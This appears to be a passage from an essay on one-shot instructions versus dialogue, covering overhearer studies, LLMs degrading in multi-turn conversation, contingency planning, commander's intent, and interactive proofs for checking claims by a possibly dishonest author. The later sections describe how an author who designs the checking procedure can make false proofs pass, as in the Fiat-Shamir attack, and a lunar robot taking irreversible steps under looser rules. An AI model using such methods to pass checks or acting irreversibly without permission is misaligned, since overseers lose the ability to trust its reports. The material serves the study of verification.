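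That precaution may slow the listener down. Novices with a tape took significantly longer to build the pump than novices on the telephone, and assembly times were longest where experts elaborated most. This correlation doesn't prove that the elaboration caused the delay, because an expert who finds a piece hard to describe may be both long-winded and unclear. But it is a reason not to assume that extra words are harmless. In the theory of mismatched expectations, a longer message narrows down what the sender could mean, but a spoken addition can do the opposite if the listener takes it for a new instruction.

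Novices with feedback were not always faster than those without it. Novices who heard their instructions, live or on tape, built the pump about three times as fast on average as those who exchanged typed messages, even though the typists could ask questions. Typing is slow, and it is awkward while holding a pump. Replies also have to come quickly to be useful. Oviatt and Cohen cite telephone research in which delays of 0.25 to 1.8 seconds disrupted the timing of conversation and made descriptions less efficient. They also cite early work on talking to computers, in which users who got no prompt response interrupted the system to elaborate and repeat themselves, much as the experts on tape did.

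### Overhearers and transcripts

An overhearer hears everything two people say to each other but cannot ask either of them anything. Schober and Clark studied overhearers in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989) and found, in Clark and Krych's summary, that overhearers make more errors than the people being addressed. According to *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025), overhearers who listened from the start did better than those who joined in the third round, but still did worse than the people taking part.

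Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account of conversation explains why an overhearer can hear every word and still not understand. The director and matcher stop working on a description as soon as both accept it. If the matcher recognizes the figure from "the rabbit", the director moves on, even if an overhearer would have needed to hear about the sleeping posture and the ears. When the matcher asks a question, the answer clears up the matcher's confusion, but the overhearer may be confused about something else.

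Boyce and colleagues tested written conversations in a similar way. They showed new people chat transcripts from tangram games and asked them to pick the figure under discussion from 12 pictures. In the first of these tests, the readers were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% by guessing, but they did worse than the original players. Outsiders could therefore often understand descriptions that a group had made up for itself. Descriptions that differed a lot from other groups' descriptions of the same figures were harder to understand.

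In a further experiment, Boyce and colleagues separated the effect of missing the history from the effect of not taking part. They picked ten games in which the players had developed distinctive shorthand. Of 196 readers, about half saw a whole game in its original order, and the others saw the same transcripts shuffled. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 2.2, and having taken part multiplied them by another 4.4. Someone who chose correctly half the time on the shuffled transcripts would therefore be correct about 69% of the time when reading in order and 91% as a player. Some of the second effect may have come from the original players trying harder, rather than from being able to respond.

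Someone reading the transcript of a planning conversation, such as a colleague taking over the work or a reviewer checking an exchange with an AI system, is in the same position as these readers. An "okay" in the transcript is evidence that the original recipient accepted a step, but little evidence that the new reader has understood it. The questions also reflect what the original recipient did not know. The new reader should start at the beginning and be able to question a participant about anything that matters. If neither participant is available, a plan rewritten for outsiders may be more useful than a complete transcript.

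A transcript or recording of a dialogue can still teach better than a lecture. In *Why students learn more from dialogue*, Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian found that college students learned more from videos of tutoring sessions than from videos of lectures, and could learn as much as the tutored students. The viewers watched in pairs and could talk to each other, so they had some feedback, but the paper cites earlier studies that found the same advantage for people watching alone. One learner's questions can evidently help another, at least when both are new to the subject.

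### When the parties share no language

In all these experiments the two people spoke the same language. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, worked out what feedback can do when the parties have not agreed on a language. In their example, a computer has to print an image on a printer. The cable works perfectly, but the computer has no information about the printer's format.

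Their theory starts from the goal, here a correctly printed page. A user tries to achieve the goal with the help of a server, and an imaginary referee decides whether it has succeeded. The user needs sensing, the ability to tell, as the referee would, whether it is making progress. It can then try one interpretation of the server after another and drop each one that doesn't lead to progress. Goldreich and colleagues proved that this works with any helpful server, meaning one with which some user could achieve the goal. A computer that can check the printed pages can therefore print on any printer that some other computer can use.

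Some tasks have a definite end, such as printing one page. They call these one-shot goals, although the user and the server may exchange many messages. They also proved the reverse for such tasks, that no strategy can work with every helpful server unless the user can sense success. A computer that cannot see the page may find the right format by luck, but it won't know that it can stop. For tasks that go on forever, sensing is sufficient but not always necessary.

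Trying every interpretation can take a very long time. If a printer responds only to the right 20-bit code, there are 1,048,576 codes to try, and each failure rules out just one. If each reply ruled out half of the remaining codes, 20 attempts would be enough. Goldreich and colleagues show that, in general, no strategy can do much better than trying everything, and they don't recommend building such a system. In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals Is Equivalent to On-Line Learning*, Juba and Vempala found efficient strategies for some simpler goals by showing that these goals amount to a standard problem of learning from mistakes. They also show the limits of sensing alone and suggest studying richer kinds of feedback.

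The pump novices could sense whether the pump worked without asking the expert, because they had a tray of water for testing. Even a novice with only written instructions could run this test and, if no water came out, try another reading of a vague line. But a failed test did not show which of a dozen pieces was in the wrong place. The Lego builders had no way to test their models. Because the models resembled nothing familiar, a wrong one looked as plausible as a right one, and builders with a tape learned of their mistakes only when the experimenter came back.

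A recipient can therefore make up for some of the missing conversation by testing the result. This works only if the recipient can carry out and interpret the test, and if mistakes do little damage, as when a failed print job wastes a sheet of paper. If a plan's first failure would be a disaster, recognizing it afterward is not much help.

### Writers and tutors

Clark and Krych raise the objection that readers seem to understand newspaper reporters and novelists, who get no immediate feedback. They answer that professional writers have learned, through training and experience, to write and revise in ways that prevent misunderstandings. The directors on tape were students speaking without preparation, so the experiment shows little about how well a careful writer could have explained the same ten models.

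Experience of this kind includes feedback from earlier readers, editors and teachers. A manual that has been tested several times reaches its next reader as a single message, but earlier readers have already asked some of that reader's questions. Their feedback helps as long as the new reader resembles them.

Research on tutoring supports this. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a student who asks why the heart goes "lub, dub". A tutor could begin by explaining that the heart has four chambers. If the tutor instead asks how many chambers it has, the student may ask what a chamber is. The explanation would then have failed at its first sentence because the student didn't know what a chamber was, which the tutor learns only through the conversation.

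VanLehn and colleagues tested whether students learn more from such exchanges than from a text that covers the same content. In seven physics experiments, some students worked with a human tutor, who spoke or typed, or with one of two computer tutors, while others studied a text in one of several ways. Tutoring was clearly better when students who had never taken college physics studied material written for students who had. When the material suited the students, whether beginners or more advanced, tutoring was not reliably better than text.

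In earlier studies that the paper reviews, tutored students usually learned more than students who only read a textbook or listened to a lecture, but usually no more than students who also had to solve problems or answer questions. In one study, students typed a paragraph-long answer to a question and then either discussed it with an expert tutor or read a model answer. The students who talked to the tutor learned no more than those who read the model answer. Comparing their own answers with the model may have given the readers much of the feedback they needed.

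LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* reports a similar pattern in the first two physics experiments. Students learned about the same amount from four forms of teaching, and all four beat reading alone by about one standard deviation, a large difference. After a certain point, more interaction did not produce more learning.

Conversation thus helps most when the writer has misjudged the reader. In theory, this is also when being unable to ask questions does harm. If the expert already knows what the recipient lacks, a good text can work as well as a conversation. The physics students also had time to study before being tested. A novice who has to assemble something correctly on the first attempt has less chance to recover from a confusing paragraph.

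### Instructions in pieces

Language models provide what looks like the strongest evidence against conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. They split each instruction into small pieces, and another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The tested models scored 39% lower on average than when they got the whole instruction at once.

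In one problem, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. He loses eight an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If a model answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will be three hours. It then has to detect that the new fact makes this answer wrong. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their mistaken answers.

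When the user sent all the pieces in one message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. The models lost some ability when the pieces came one at a time, but they also became much less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and found that the score in a model's best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem in the two models they tested for this. The two reasoning models in the main experiment, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did no better than the others.

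The problem has continued in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and three others. All five scored lower when the instructions came in pieces, by 13.7 to 22.4 points out of 100. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but Luna lost the least, so doing well with a single message did not guarantee doing well in a conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the same problem in models that answer questions with the help of a document search. The search improved the answers but did not remove the loss, partly because it found different documents when the question came in pieces.

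Li and colleagues also tested whether the models were misled by their own earlier replies. They kept the user's messages, replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by 2.7 points, roughly a seventh of the average loss. Individual results changed much more than the average. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, while 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. On average, removing the replies helped when the model had to call software functions and hurt when it had to write code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping.

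None of these tests measures the main benefit of a conversation. The simulated user knows from the start everything the model needs, and the single message contains all of it. In the conversation, the user starts with only a small part of it and reveals the rest piece by piece, whether or not the model asks. The models often asked for clarification, and the simulated user tried to choose a piece that fitted the question, but a good question could at most change the order in which the facts arrived. The experiments therefore compare giving the facts all at once with giving the same facts gradually, and the models do better when they get them all at once.

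The directors in the Lego experiment didn't have a complete message to send. They thought they had described the model well enough, but many were wrong. A fair test of clarification would also need a sender who is unsure what the recipient needs. Chu and Shen's test with the manual of error codes comes closer to this, and the models in it did better when the one that needed an entry could ask for it first.

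People also give instructions in installments, but the listener usually treats each one as partial. A builder who hears "take a blue block of four" says "m-hm" and waits for the rest. The models in these tests had no warning that more was coming, and many of them gave a full answer before the request was complete. Real users often leave things out at first, so this weakness matters in practice. However, it is a weakness in how models handle a conversation, and it doesn't show that a single message can replace a conversation.

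Laban and colleagues also tested two of the older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in conversations where the user repeated all the pieces of the task in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6 and GPT-4o-mini's from 50.4 to 66.5. When the models got the same list with no conversation before it, they scored 90.9 and 84.4, so the earlier conversation lowered their scores by 14 to 18 points even when the last message contained everything. Someone who has used a conversation to find out what a task requires may therefore get a better result by writing up the requirements and giving them to the model in a new session.

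## When events depart from the plan

In the cases so far, either the expert or the recipient knew the missing fact and could supply it when asked. The recipient knew which error code the machine showed, or the expert knew which hole "the little hole" was. Other facts don't exist yet when the expert writes. Nobody knows whether a cap will crack when the novice presses it on, so no conversation beforehand can settle that. The expert can leave such events out, write instructions for each of them, or stay in touch while the novice works.

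### Sequences, branches and live advice

In AI planning, the study of how to find actions that reach a goal, a conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that works in every situation the recipient might be in. A contingent plan gives different actions for different observations. Brafman and Shani (2014) define it as a tree in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*. The recipient carries out the action at the root, observes the result, and follows the branch for that observation to the next action.

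The running example is a puzzle on a four-by-four board. An agent has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each of two monsters hides in one of two squares, and the agent can't see them but can smell one from a neighboring square. The agent can enter the goal corner from only two squares, and a monster sits in one of them. Every fixed route therefore fails in at least half of the cases, so no conformant plan exists. A contingent plan needs two sniffs, and the result of the first determines where the agent takes the second. It also needs four branches, one for each arrangement of the monsters.

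With live advice, the expert chooses one action, hears what happened and then chooses the next. Brafman and Shani's program works similarly. It assumes that one possible situation is the true one, makes a simple plan for it, and makes a new plan when an observation contradicts the assumption.

### How a complete plan grows

Suppose a job can take an unexpected turn at ten points, with three possible outcomes at each. Events could then take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different courses. If the right response always depends on everything that has happened so far, a complete plan needs 3 + 9 + 27 + … + 59,049 = 88,572 instructions, or about 1,770 pages at 50 to the page. A live adviser gives only ten answers, because events take only one course. A recipient with the complete plan would also use only ten instructions, but the expert can't tell in advance which ten. The INDEX problem has the same structure,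 except that here even the recipient doesn't know at the start which entries will matter.

Branches make a plan harder to check as well as longer. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (Meuleau and Smith, 2012) describes the daily plans that NASA made for a Mars rover. Scientists and operators had to be able to understand and change each plan, there was little time to simulate it in detail, and the rover had limited storage and a slow link to Earth. Anyone who has to approve an AI system's plan in advance has a similar reason to want few branches. To limit branching, Meuleau and Smith looked for the best plan with at most *k* branch points. Their method treats "observe and branch" as a special action that the plan can include only *k* times, and works backward from the end to find where that action is most valuable. With *k* = 0, the result is a fixed sequence.

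Planning during the work avoids preparing for events that never happen. But as *Planning for Contingencies* points out, an action taken before the rest of the plan is ready can make the goal impossible to reach. A mild form of this problem arose when Goodman's expert had the apprentice fit the spout before remembering the red valve. The apprentice could undo the mistake by taking the pump apart again, which wouldn't be possible after cutting a board too short.

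### Rules in place of branches

A complete plan is this long only if each response depends on the whole history. If each response depends only on the latest outcome, 30 instructions are enough, three for each of the ten points. If a given outcome also calls for the same response wherever it occurs, the expert needs to give only three instructions.

A general rule can be far shorter than a tree that spells out every case. *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) gives an example in which someone packs items of two types, A and B, into a container and learns each item's size only by putting it in. For the sizes in the example, the best method is to pack an item of type A when an odd number of units of space remain and one of type B when an even number remain, as long as both types are left. With three or more units left, the type that the rule picks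 is slightly more likely to fit. The rule takes one line, while a tree that spelled it out for 20 items would have at least 184,756 endings.

The recipient has to understand more to use the rule than to use the tree. The tree only requires matching an observation to a branch, while the rule requires keeping track of the remaining space and knowing which items are type A. The rule is also right only for the sizes that Dean and colleagues assumed, but its one line does not include this limit. A packer with different items could keep applying it without noticing that it no longer helps.

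Everyday rules also depend on what the novice already knows. "Tighten the cap until it is snug" replaces separate instructions for caps that are loose, stiff or slightly warped, but only for a novice who knows how snug feels. An expert at the table would notice if the novice stopped too early. The writer of an instruction sheet can instead add a test, such as turning the pump upside down to see whether the cap leaks, so that the novice can check the result without knowing how snug feels.

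### What a fixed plan loses

Sometimes the expert can leave out all the branches and lose little. Dean and colleagues introduced a measure of this loss, the adaptivity gap. For any one problem, they compare the best average result of someone who can react to events with the best average result of someone who has to follow a fixed sequence. The adaptivity gap is the largest value this ratio can take over all problems of the same kind:

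adaptivity gap = max (best average result with feedback ÷ best average result without feedback)

In the stochastic knapsack problem, someone puts items of known value and uncertain size into a knapsack, one at a time, until an item doesn't fit. That last item adds no value. Scheduling jobs before a deadline is the same problem, with time in place of space.

An example from Dean and colleagues, restated as a schedule, has a ten-hour day and three jobs worth one point each. Job 1 takes two or six hours with even odds, job 2 takes eight, and job 3 takes four or nine with even odds. The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3. Job 1 always gets done, and job 2 only if job 1 took two hours, so the average is 1.5 points.

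A worker who can look at the clock after job 1 does better. If job 1 has taken two hours, job 2 will fit exactly, for a total of two points. If it has taken six, job 2 cannot fit, but job 3 has an even chance of fitting. The average is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 points, which is 7/6 of the best fixed result.

The worker also earns 1.75 points on average without a live adviser, by following a note that reads "if job 1 takes six hours, do job 3 next." The adaptivity gap therefore measures what the recipient loses by not reacting to events at all. An expert who can write down the right reactions in advance can prevent that loss without a conversation.

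Dean and colleagues proved that the gap for the stochastic knapsack is at most 4. For any number of items and any uncertainty about their sizes, some fixed order achieves, on average, at least a quarter of the value that the best adaptive method achieves. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, found problems in which feedback improves the average by a factor of about 1.37, so the largest possible gap is between about 1.37 and 4.

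They also studied a harsher version in which an item that doesn't fit wipes out everything earned so far, as when a drone collecting samples runs out of battery before it gets home. The gap is then between 2 and 8.47. Checking the remaining space once partway through can raise the average by a factor of up to 1.69 over the best fixed plan. One well-timed check can therefore greatly help a recipient who can't stay in continuous contact with the expert.

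*Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) studies a different kind of problem, in which someone chooses among uncertain items and each further item adds less to what the others already provide. It finds a gap of exactly e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, so the best fixed choice achieves at least 63% of the best adaptive result.

A bounded gap still allows large losses. A loss of three quarters is within Dean and colleagues' bound, and the bound applies to averages, so a particular run can go much worse. The calculation also requires the expert to know which events are possible and how likely they are, so it leaves out any event the expert never thought of.

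In other problems, no constant bounds the gap. Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First*, studied problems with one set of limits on which options a person can inspect and another on which inspected options they can keep. Under very general limits, the gap grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of options, so squaring the number of options about quadruples the gap. The person with feedback gains by inspecting the most valuable options first and using the results to choose the less valuable ones.

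The gap can also grow exponentially. Suppose a route passes through ten pairs of doors, and one door in each pair, chosen at random, is locked. A traveler with a fixed list of lefts and rights gets through with probability 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024, while a traveler who looks at the doors always gets through. In the knapsack problem, a short job is a sensible choice whatever happened before it, but here each action is right in only one of two situations. But the expert can fix the list with a small change, by writing "take the door that isn't locked". A large gap is a reason to let the recipient react, but the expert may be able to describe the right reaction in a few words.

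### Steps that nobody can undo

All this assumes that the expert can foresee the possible events. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of a robot that maintains an uncrewed base on the Moon and runs into problems that its written procedures don't cover. In one mission, a power unit trips again after a reset because a module inside has failed, and the spare in storage doesn't work either. The robot could take a working module from a unit that is still running, but removing it would ruin its connector, so the robot needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

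Under the written procedures, a system retries a failed step up to three times, then stops and waits for new instructions. Two systems that followed such procedures completed none of seven missions with unexpected faults or obstacles. A robot that used a large AI model to make new plans on site completed 20 of 21 runs on the same missions. The comparison counts stopping as failure, but stopping is a sensible last instruction when the plan has no other steps to try, as long as waiting is safe and someone can answer.

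Huang and colleagues didn't trust the model's plans and limited when the robot could act on them. The robot could take a reversible step on an assumption, but had to verify every condition before an irreversible one. In 58 runs under this rule, it never took an irreversible step whose conditions were false. Under a looser rule that let it act on anything it had not seen disproved, it took such a step eight times in 36 runs, though the researchers had deliberately inserted premature steps into some of those runs. In six of the eight cases, the robot put cargo onto an occupied stand and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the robot couldn't pick it up. The check required by the stricter rule prevented this and usually took 5.7 seconds.

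When the robot verified everything, including reversible steps, the typical run took 1.5 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.1 times when it verified only before irreversible steps. These times exclude the model's thinking. The writer of a one-shot plan can also limit verification to irreversible steps by marking the steps that can't be undone and listing what the recipient should check before each one.

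### Commander's intent

A military order usually includes a statement of the commander's intent, which describes the purpose of the operation and what the situation should look like at the end. Subordinates are supposed to use it to choose their own actions when the plan no longer applies.

Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer and professor at the US Military Academy, tested whether this works and reported the results in Military Review (2000). Four battalion commanders each had a week to turn an order from above into an order for their battalion, including a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their orders, which they presented to the battalion commander.

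An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something blocked the company from carrying out its task, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger goal. In the other, the company finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said what the companies should do. The company commanders, who could not ask questions, reasoned aloud on video about what they would do. The battalion commander then judged whether each response matched what the battalion commander had said.

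The 16 company commanders had two reports each, making 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged 17 of them, or 53%, to match their intent. Three of these matches were coincidences, because the company commander had misread the situation and happened to choose the same action. Leaving those out gives 14 matches, or 44%.

*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) gives a main figure of 34% for the same 32 episodes. This figure excludes the coincidences and three responses that differed substantially from what the battalion commander wanted but that the commander had accepted as being along the right lines, which leaves 11 matches. The 53% measures how often the senior commander was satisfied, and the 34% measures how often a subordinate reached the intended decision for something like the intended reasons. The coincidences clearly don't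 show successful communication, but the other three responses are harder to classify because intent is supposed to leave room for different actions.

Company commanders whose responses matched had typically worked out where friendly and enemy forces were and referred to the statement of intent. The others generally didn't refer to it. Some of these commanders stuck to their assigned task even though events nearby had put the larger goal at risk, and others wanted more information before acting. The two commanders had worked together for between one week and 21 months, and this made no visible difference, but 16 people are too few to rule out an effect.

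The study had no comparison group in which company commanders could radio the battalion commander about the new situation, so it can't show how many mismatches a conversation would have prevented. Every group had a statement of intent, so the study also can't show how much, if at all, the statements helped. Shattuck didn't measure how often two battalion commanders would have agreed about the same report. If experienced officers often differ, some mismatches reflect ordinary differences in tactical judgment. A response that didn't match might also have worked.

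The orders weren't purely one-shot either, since the company commanders had presented their own plans to the battalion commander. In this, the company commanders resembled the novice who reads the sheet and calls the expert before building. Reading a plan back can reveal a misunderstanding of its expected course, but it may not show what the recipient would do if the plan broke down. Shattuck and Woods suggest testing that with hypothetical situations. In Shattuck's proposed training, the commander and the subordinates each work through three to five invented reports and then compare their reasoning on video. A few such cases can expose a difference that would affect many branches of the plan, such as two officers using "delay" to mean different things, even though they can't cover all of the thousands of branches.

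### Goals or steps

Stating a goal leaves the recipient free to find another way when the planned one fails. *Plans and Situated Actions*, a study of how people and machines communicate, describes plans as "inherently vague", because people make them to accommodate events they can't foresee. Shattuck and Woods cite an earlier study of technicians working with an automated expert system, in which the correct path to a solution departed from the prepared procedure in 78% of cases.

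Commanders often find it hard to leave the steps out. Shattuck quotes a brigade commander's long written statement of intent, most of which tells each unit what to do. When a battalion commander asked for clarification, the brigade commander answered in three short sentences that the unit had to get its task right because another force could not get through otherwise. Shattuck calls this answer arguably clearer than the written version. By asking, the battalion commander learned the reason for the task, which a subordinate would need if the task became impossible.

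People who are given only goals can fail to coordinate, because the goals don't specify how to divide the work among them. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan gave each of his brigade commanders a target and a direction and told them not to ask for more men or arms during the fighting. At one point, a whole brigade stood by while two others fought for an objective.

In *Adaptive use of vagueness to coordinate joint action*, Yu and Thompson tested when people prefer a vague plan for dividing work. Participants believed that they and a partner had to collect two items from a grid in as few steps as possible. For each of 12 grids, the participant sent the partner one of two plans. In the specific plan, the participant took the item closest to them and the partner took the other. In the vague plan, each took an item that was "reasonably close".

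The 40 participants mostly chose the specific plan when it divided the items clearly better. When it would have sent the partner on a long detour to save the participant a few steps, they tended to choose the vague plan, which left the partner free to find the better division. In a second experiment, 199 people played a series of grids and then recommended one plan to a future player who would face the same series. The more often the specific plan had been a poor choice in their series, the more likely they were to recommend the vague one. An expert writing a single message for unknown conditions faces a similar choice between a specific plan and a vague one.

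Because the partner didn't exist, these experiments measured which plan people chose but not how well it worked. Participants had only two ready-made plans and could not discuss them. Yu and Thompson separately asked people what each plan meant on different grids. When one division of the items was clearly better, nearly everyone took the vague plan to mean that division. But people accepted either division as consistent with the plan when each player was equally far from both items, so two players following it could easily have headed for the same item. Either the instruction "You take the coin" or a one-word reply would have prevented that.

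## Checking a plan by questioning its author

A recipient who has to judge a plan cannot assume, as the company commanders could, that it is worth following. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a recipient with limited time can check a claim by an author who has unlimited ability but may be dishonest. For claims that are definitely true or false, they have worked out what a recipient can learn from a written proof and what more the recipient can learn by questioning the author.

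Any method of checking a plan by questioning its author must be sound and complete. It is sound if the recipient rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the author says, and complete if the recipient usually accepts a true claim that the author defends honestly.

### Written proofs and interrogations

Some plans contain all the proof a recipient needs. If an expert claims that a van can visit 100 shops in under 1,000 kilometers, the route is the proof, and the recipient only has to add up the distances. Whether such a route exists is a question in *NP*, the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a written proof that the recipient can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an AI proves its answer about a logical formula by providing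 values that make the formula true.

It is harder to prove in writing that no shorter route exists, or that a plan works whatever happens. If 20 circumstances each have two possible outcomes, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and the obvious proof goes through all of them.

*IP*, short for interactive proof, is the class of problems that the recipient can settle by asking the expert random questions, with a small risk of error. Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP equals *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, as well as problems such as deciding whether a player can force a win in a board game of limited length, where a plan must include a reply to every move the opponent might make.

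Interrogation can therefore establish some claims that have no quickly checkable written proof if and only if PSPACE is larger than NP. Most researchers believe that it is, but nobody has proved it.

The gain from questioning also depends on randomness in the questions. If the expert could predict every question, it could write out the whole exchange in advance as an ordinary written proof, which the recipient could check alone.

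### Telling two diagrams apart

Suppose an expert shows the recipient two wiring diagrams, each with 12 unlabeled terminals joined by lines, and claims that they are different circuits. If they were the same circuit drawn differently, the expert could prove it by saying which terminal in one corresponds to which in the other. To use such matchings to prove that the circuits differ, the expert would have to rule out all 12! (about 479 million) of them. Mathematicians call this problem graph non-isomorphism.

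The recipient can check the claim by testing whether the expert can tell the diagrams apart:

1. The recipient secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams.
2. The recipient redraws it with the terminals in random positions and shows the expert the result.
3. The expert says which diagram it came from.
4. The recipient rejects the claim if the answer is wrong, and otherwise starts again with a new toss.

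If the circuits differ, a sufficiently able expert always answers correctly. If they are the same, the redrawn diagram is equally likely to have come from either, so even an expert with unlimited ability can only guess. A false claim that the circuits differ therefore survives one round with probability 1/2 and ten rounds with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. After twenty rounds, the probability is about one in a million.

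A false claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. The chance that a claim is false once it has passed is different, and it is higher for a recipient who hears mostly false claims than for one who hears mostly true ones.

### Checking a million cases in 20 rounds

Using Lund and colleagues' method, the recipient can check the plan that faces 1,048,576 combinations of circumstances by questioning the expert. The recipient must be able to write the conditions for failure as a formula that equals 1 for combinations in which the plan fails and 0 for those in which it works. The expert's claim that the plan always works then becomes the claim that the formula's values over all combinations add up to zero.

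The formula must be a polynomial, an expression built by adding and multiplying, so that it gives a value for any numbers, not just 0 and 1. Suppose no circumstance appears in it to a power higher than the fifth. To keep the numbers short, the parties use only remainders after division by a prime near a billion.

The expert first sends a short polynomial giving the total as a function of the first circumstance. The recipient checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to zero, as claimed. The recipient then replaces the first circumstance with a random number, such as 48,213, and asks the expert to defend the polynomial's value at that number. They repeat this for each remaining circumstance.

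If the plan fails in some combination, the expert has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round, because the values of the correct one do not add up to zero. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most five of the billion or so numbers, so the expert almost certainly has to defend another false claim. After 20 rounds, random numbers have replaced all the circumstances, and the recipient evaluates the original formula once to check the last claim. The chance that a false claim survives is at most 20 × 5 in a billion, or one in ten million.

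### Committing before the questions

An expert who knew the random numbers in advance could choose wrong polynomials that happened to be right at those numbers, so the questions must come after the expert has committed to an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) illustrates this with a professor who grades only ten of a student's 100 homework problems. The student locks each answer in a box, the professor draws ten numbers from a hat, and the student opens those boxes. A student who knew the numbers beforehand could solve only those ten problems.

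If 20 of the 100 answers are wrong, opening ten random boxes will miss all of them about 10% of the time. If only one is wrong, it will miss it 90% of the time. Spot checks therefore usually catch widespread errors but rarely catch a single one, which matters when one wrong step can ruin the plan. The interrogation about the 20 circumstances avoids this weakness because a single failing combination makes the expert's first polynomial wrong almost everywhere.

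Commitment also stops an expert from changing the plan to suit each question. If the expert answers "what if the road is closed?" with a new route, the recipient's earlier checks applied to a different plan.

### Turning an interrogation into one message

Someone who wasn't present has little reason to trust a transcript of an interrogation, because the questioner could have colluded with the expert (*How to prove false statements part 2*, 2025). Unlike the overhearers of the tangram descriptions, a reader may understand every line of the transcript and still not know whether the questions were random.

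Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way around this in 1986. Their method uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that looks random. Finding data that produces a chosen string is practically impossible. Instead of putting the 100 answers in locked boxes, the student publishes a hash of each one. The student then applies the function to the whole list of hashes and uses the result to pick which answers to reveal. Anyone can repeat this calculation, so nobody has to draw numbers from a hat. The student can produce both sides of the interrogation alone and send them as a single message.

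The expert now sees the recipient's random choices, so the method doesn't work directly for the wiring diagrams, where the coin toss has to remain secret. However, Goldwasser and Sipser proved in 1986 that any interrogation with secret coins can be replaced by one in which the expert sees each toss as it happens.

David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the method is secure, assuming that the hash function's output is as good as truly random and that the expert has limited computing power. In a live interrogation, a lying expert might have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection. Working alone, the same expert can draft about a thousand versions of a false proof and send one that passes. A one-message proof therefore needs a far smaller chance of error than a live interrogation.

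In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements in a commercially used version of this method, whichever hash function it used. According to Quanta Magazine, the system proves that a program gives a certain output on an input that only the prover knows. It hashes the program as the commitment, then uses further hashes to choose which steps of the program's run to check. The researchers built a program that takes its own hash as the secret input, calculates which steps the system will check, and makes those steps look right. They could also hide this program inside a useful one. For example, a program for grading homework would still give every student the correct grade, but its owner could "prove" that it had passed a set of wrong answers.

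A company that sold such a system quickly patched it. Another defense requires the program under examination to be simpler than the hash function, so that it cannot contain the function and predict the questions. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to systems that run a program to generate the statement to be proved. The remedy there is to derive the first question from the generated statement instead of from the program.

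Experts disagree about the practical danger. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that ordinary programming bugs worry him more in the near term, while Eylon Yogev thought someone could easily use the attack to steal money. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) calls the circumstances highly contrived but says the result rules out general proofs of security.

A single message can thus replace an interrogation if its author cannot predict the questions or retry until they are favorable. The attack succeeds because the author also designs the program the questions are about. An expert who writes both a plan and the procedure for checking it has a similar opportunity to cheat.

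### Reviewers who make mistakes

In all these methods, the recipient carries out every check perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes what happens when the checker is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In its example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer picks a requirement at random, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap, and asks the model for the relevant entries. The organizer then compares them with the original records and rejects the schedule if any check fails.

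Let *q* be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the organizer carries out correctly, and *c* the smallest chance that the organizer does carry it out correctly. A check can be relied on to catch a false claim only if both things go right, so

chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Multiplying this bound over all the checks gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. A true claim must also pass every check. If *a* is the smallest chance that the model gives an adequate answer, a true claim passes each check with probability at least *ac*, and multiplying these probabilities gives a lower limit on the chance of accepting it. More checks therefore protect better against false claims but also reject more true ones.

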